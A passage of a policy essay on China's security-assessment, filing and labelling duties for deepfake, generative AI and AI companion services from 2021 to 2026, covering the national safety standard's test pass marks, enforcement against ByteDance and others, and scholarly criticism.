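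**Penalties.** The draft contained fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for cases that other laws did not cover. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) shows that these would have applied to firms that skipped either kind of assessment, if they then refused to put this right or the circumstances were grave. Regulators would have had a specific fine for the failing that led to the summons, but they dropped it from the final text. Article 22 of that text, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, refers to penalties in other laws and adds only that these should be heavier if the consequences are serious. The reason for the change is unclear, but it was probably not a lack of authority, since the same three bodies had helped to set fines of the same size in the algorithm rules.

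The Provisions cover live voice chat only if it involves synthetic media. Duihuaba, the short-lived copy of Clubhouse, would have had no duties under them if it carried only its users' natural voices, but a tool for disguising voices would have counted as deep synthesis. The Provisions changed almost nothing for social audio apps, which made up most of the known products behind the summons. These apps remained subject to the 2018 regulation, as they had been when the CAC summoned the firms. An app that used an algorithm to recommend rooms would also have come under the 2021 algorithm rules.

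### A face-swap app in March 2021 and January 2023

The Provisions affected a face-swap app such as Quyan's much more. The comparison below assumes that users can post their videos publicly and that the app therefore meets the public-opinion test.

| Duty | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the service before launch | Yes, with a report to the CAC and police | Yes, as before |
| Assess the face-editing tool itself | No separate duty | Yes, even if users cannot post videos |
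| Prompt users to get consent | No such duty, though the civil code protects a person's likeness | Yes |
| Label the video visibly | Yes, if it is not genuine | Yes, if it could confuse or mislead |
| Add a technical mark | No | Yes, to every video |
| Review content | Detect unlawful and fake videos | Review both the user's material and the result |
| File the algorithm | No | Yes, within ten working days of starting the service |
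| Pass an app-store check of assessment and filing | No specific requirement | Yes |
| Fine in the rules for skipping the assessment | None | None |

Suppose that in January 2023 a user wants to put a politician's face into a film scene. The firm should already have assessed the tool and the service and filed its algorithm. It must verify the user's identity, for example through a mobile phone number, before letting the user publish anything. It must also remind the user to get the politician's consent, and it must review the uploaded picture and the finished video, by software or by hand. If the video is lawful, the firm must add a technical mark, as well as a visible label if viewers might take the video for real. If the video spreads false information, the firm must publish a correction and report it to the authorities.

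The rules in force in March 2021 did not require most of these steps. The algorithm rules had required one of them, filing, since March 2022. The older labelling duty also continued, because the Provisions did not repeal the 2019 rules on online audio and video.

### Did the summons lead to the rules?

The CAC does not list the summons among its reasons for the new rules. In a Chinese note attached to the draft, which DigiChina reproduces below its translation, the agency gives three grounds. It cites instructions from the party, including the December 2020 outline. It says criminals were using the technology to damage reputations and to impersonate people for fraud. It also says it needed to develop three earlier sets of rules, which covered online content in general, audio and video, and recommendation algorithms. The official announcement of the final version, printed in Zhengzhou Daily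 (2022), again cites defamation and fraud, as well as the need to improve supervision and help the industry develop.

Official explanations of this kind usually cite laws and party documents, so the CAC might have left out the summons even if it had mattered. Sheehan's history is better evidence, because he spoke to people who had advised on the drafting of the algorithm rules. They told him that a magazine article about the dangerous working conditions of food-delivery drivers had prompted the clause protecting such workers, which nobody could have guessed from the legal text. His account of the deep synthesis rules covers the face-swap scandals of 2019, Tencent's report and the party's outline, but does not mention the summons.

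Journalists and consultants writing in December 2022 did not link the summons to the provisions either. Sixth Tone recalled the uproar over the face-swap app Zao, and the timeline in China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023* starts with the 2019 rules. Global Times came closest in January 2022, when its article on the draft mentioned the summons and the removal of the app Avatarify as background, but it did not suggest that either had led to the draft. No scholar is known to have shown a causal link.

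Sheehan describes a general pattern in which regulators began with "blunt corporate punishments" and went on to write increasingly thorough rules. He is referring mainly to the 2018 punishments of ByteDance's apps. The summons does not fit this order, because the first rules on deepfakes came before it.

The app-store checks offer a stronger argument for a link. In early 2021 several voice-chat apps had reached the public without an assessment, and requiring stores to check for one would be a sensible response. But the CAC had already ordered the removal of Reface and other apps in 2020, so it did not need the summons to see how useful the stores could be. The missing fine also counts against a link. If the summons had convinced officials that the assessment duty was too weak, they would have had good reason to keep the fine in the draft. They may, however, have thought the power to suspend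 a service made small fines unnecessary.

Concern about fraud may also connect the summons to the Provisions. The trade report *Chinese Government Questions Voice Tech Companies About Security Measures* (2021) presented the summons as a discussion about preventing fraud and identity theft, which were also among the reasons for the Provisions. However, the CAC's complaint in March 2021 was about missing assessments, and by late 2022 it had more recent cases to cite. In December 2022, Global Times reported that a victim in Wenzhou had lost nearly 50,000 yuan to criminals who used an AI-generated version of a friend's face. The Hangzhou Internet Court had also ordered an app developer to apologise to a woman and pay her 5,000 yuan for using her videos as face-swap templates without permission. Sixth Tone cites a Tsinghua University report that found ten times as much deepfake video in 2021 as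 in 2017.

The summons and the Provisions more likely had a common cause. Sheehan writes that the CAC left much of the regulation to companies between 2015 and 2019 and intervened more directly from 2020 to 2022. With this more direct approach and instructions from the Central Committee to regulate deepfakes, the CAC would probably have enforced its old rules and written new ones in any case.

The summons could still have influenced the details. According to the CAC's note on the draft, officials studied companies, research institutes and universities to learn about the technology and its risks. The eleven firms had been told to assess the same risks a few months earlier, and their reports would have been useful to the drafters. But the CAC has not named the companies it studied or said whether its drafters read the reports.

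## The assessment duty applied to generative AI, 2023 to 2026

On 10 July 2023, six months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The measures came into force on 15 August and cover any service that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

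Article 17 reuses the public-opinion test. A provider whose service meets it must carry out a security assessment under the relevant state rules and file its algorithm under the 2021 algorithm rules. An April 2023 draft named the 2018 Assessment Regulation as the rule to follow and would have applied it to every generative AI service open to the public.

The test does not fit chatbots well. The 2018 regulation lists forums, chat rooms and other places where people address one another, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A firm could argue that a chatbot therefore gives the public no channel for expressing opinions. Few firms seem to have relied on that argument, since hundreds of services have gone through the procedure.

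### Filing as a licence in practice

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement. A provider files its algorithm with the national CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. Software with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing. Article 17 does not mention the provincial filing, which officials developed out of the security assessment.

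A firm must complete the provincial filing before the public launch. Officials examine the firm's assessment and the model itself, ask for changes, and withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. Inke had faced no such wait with Duihuaba in 2021. The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, suggests that a firm only notifies the authorities, which is close to how algorithm filing works, since it is due only after a service starts.

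If an application calls a model that has already completed its filing, the application's developer only has to register with the local CAC office. By 1 November 2025, 611 services had completed filing and 306 applications had registered, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). Another 48 services completed filing and 46 applications registered in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

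App stores help enforce the system. Huawei has added a specific check of generative AI filings and labels to its app review, according to a CAC notice of July 2026 reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). A developer that cannot show a filing may therefore lose access to customers before any official penalizes it.

### The current pass marks

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, gives firms numerical targets for their assessments. It builds on a technical document of February 2024, which followed a draft of October 2023. The standard is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion test, and one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration. It is formally only recommended, but a firm that wants officials to accept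 its filing has good reason to meet it.

The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba's cloud business, Kuaishou and a NetEase company, all from corporate groups that regulators summoned in 2021. Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry also took part.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
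| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and by software | 1,000 test questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and spreading pornography or false information. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, such as using their likeness without permission, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

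When a firm tests a chatbot by hand, no more than 100 of 1,000 answers can contain a listed risk. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the firm cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all, and has to get it to give acceptable political answers.

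The firm must also keep the test up to date. The standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. After an important change to the model, the firm needs to assess it again internally.

The eight items in the 2018 regulation contain no such numbers, so a firm could describe its moderation staff and complaint procedures without showing how often its safeguards failed. The new standard makes failure easier to see, although much still depends on judgement, such as whether an answer harms the national image.

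CSET, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly. For example, the standard requires consent for personal information in training data, which would be very hard to check across billions of web pages.

### Labels and heavier penalties

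Labelling duties became much more detailed in September 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect alongside a mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The standard sets out how to apply the labels and gives examples. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), AI-generated material published online needs a visible label for the audience and hidden metadata for tracing who is responsible. Providers must also submit information about their labels when they file an algorithm or report a security assessment, so officials can consider the labels together with the filing or assessment.

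The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment matters for synthetic media because most of the CAC's rules on it rely on other laws for their penalties. In a commentary on the amendment, Fang Yu writes that the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Most app makers do not run critical infrastructure, so they are more likely to be affected by another change Fang describes, which increases the liability of platforms that fail to look for unlawful content or to cooperate with regulators.

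The 2018 Assessment Regulation appears to still be in force, with no sign that the CAC and the police ministry have amended or repealed it. Later rules that refer to "relevant state rules" still depend on it. The wider rules on internet services may soon change, as the CAC issued a draft revision on 3 July 2026. *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (Mok, 2026) reports that the draft would require providers to carry out "dynamic verification" of users' account information.

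### AI companions

The newest assessment duty applies to AI companions, which imitate a human personality and offer users a continuing emotional relationship. The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final rules with four other bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

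These rules do not use the public-opinion test. Under Article 22 of the text issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, every provider of such a service must assess it and send a report to the provincial CAC office when any of the following applies:

- The provider launches the service or adds a companion function to an existing one.
- New technology changes the service greatly.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
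- A security risk could affect national security or the public interest.
- The CAC or another responsible department specifies some other circumstance.

A provincial or higher office can also order an assessment. The 2018 regulation has similar triggers, but it gives no figure for growth in users.

A start-up that releases a virtual-friend app would have to assess it at launch, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises that the report is due beforehand. If the app attracts 100,000 monthly users, the start-up must assess it again, even if the product has not changed. A new model that greatly alters how the virtual friend behaves would require a third assessment.

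The contents of the assessment have changed too. Under Article 23, the assessment covers training data, how the provider recognises and helps users in extreme distress, users' ages and time spent on the service, and protections for children and elderly people. More of the 2018 list concerns identifying users, keeping records of them and helping the police. Provincial offices must review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing.

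The December draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China allowed officials to suspend a service but contained no fines. The final rules add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. These fines apply where other laws set no penalty. Earlier rules had set no fine for a missing assessment. A large company would still lose much more from an order to stop the service than from these fines.

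### Enforcement since 2025

ByteDance, one of the eleven firms summoned in 2021, was summoned again in 2026. On 28 April, the CAC announced action over three of its products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the companion app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that inspectors found the products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures, according to GMT8 Press's *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026).

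MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) describes how the national CAC directed its local offices to summon the operators. The CAC probably organised the 2021 meetings the same way. But this time the local offices also ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible. The published accounts do not name those people or describe their punishments, and they mention no fine for the company.

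The ByteDance case concerned labels. The deep synthesis case, one of ten that the CAC published in September 2025, is closer to the 2021 summons because its legal ground was the assessment duty. It involved a technology company in Zhejiang, according to Digital Policy Alert. The CAC was therefore still finding firms that had neglected the duty more than four years after it publicly reminded eleven companies of it.

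Other cases led to penalties more quickly. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for mobile apps that had broken the labelling rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In December Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties for an AI platform in the city's Rongchang district. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that the operator had not set up the required security and moderation systems and that its chatbot had produced prohibited material.

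The largest action began on 30 April 2026, two days after the ByteDance announcement. It was a national CAC campaign against abuses of AI, including deepfake services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). The main problems listed in the CAC's July notice, reproduced by Merits & Tree, include weak moderation, missing labels and models that had not completed filing or registration. By 6 July, authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) says that China removed them all, but the Chinese term is broader and could include milder measures. The notice does not show how many of these products lacked a filing.

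National figures suggest that an interview is common but not always the first step. In 2025, authorities held 5,811 interviews, issued 1,646 warnings and shut down 9,637 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). Even if every interview had been with a different service that was later shut down, about 3,800 services would have been shut down without one. Many of the closed sites may have had no operator whom officials could find. A company such as ByteDance, with an office and a legal representative, is still likely to get an interview before, or at least along with, any other penalty.

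The CAC now names products, legal grounds and types of penalty when it announces cases, but it rarely gives enough detail to show whether a firm has fixed the problem. The assessment reports remain private.

### Does the duty work?

Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo of Fudan University in Shanghai argue in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026) that China's rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling, together with laws in Europe and the United States, are gradually filling a gap in regulation. They find that leading AI applications generally follow the rules fairly well when users ask for harmful content. They worry more about smaller firms, which may bypass safeguards because they need profit and market share.

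The ByteDance case counts against their view of large companies, at least on labelling. Their concern about small firms is more convincing. The 14,000 products in the 2026 campaign outnumber the 917 services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the previous November. Some of the 14,000 may have had a filing and broken a different rule, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many small developers never file or register.

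Xin and Wang also point out that AI models do not behave consistently, which makes it hard to reproduce a harmful output after an incident and decide who is responsible. This is also a problem for assessments, because a model can pass on a sample of 1,000 questions and still give a dangerous answer to one that nobody thought to test.

Two other Chinese scholars, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), criticise the companion rules for imprecise definitions and for leaving unclear which companies must comply. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers of companion services, and a system for testing risks in advance. Their proposal implies that the existing self-assessments are too weak a check, even with provincial review.

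The campaign group Human Rights in China objects to the purpose of the controls. Its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that the government is increasingly building political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The national standard supports this criticism, since it lists political content first among its risks and requires firms to filter their training data for it. On this view, a more effective assessment would do more harm because it would suppress political speech more thoroughly.

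The duty probably works best for controlling large, well-known services before they reach the public. The firms that run them need app stores, have staff who can run the tests, and cannot easily hide from a provincial office. There is much less evidence that the duty reduces fraud or other harm from deepfakes. Xinhua reports that people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before. The CAC has published no comparison of harm from services that did and did not complete an assessment.
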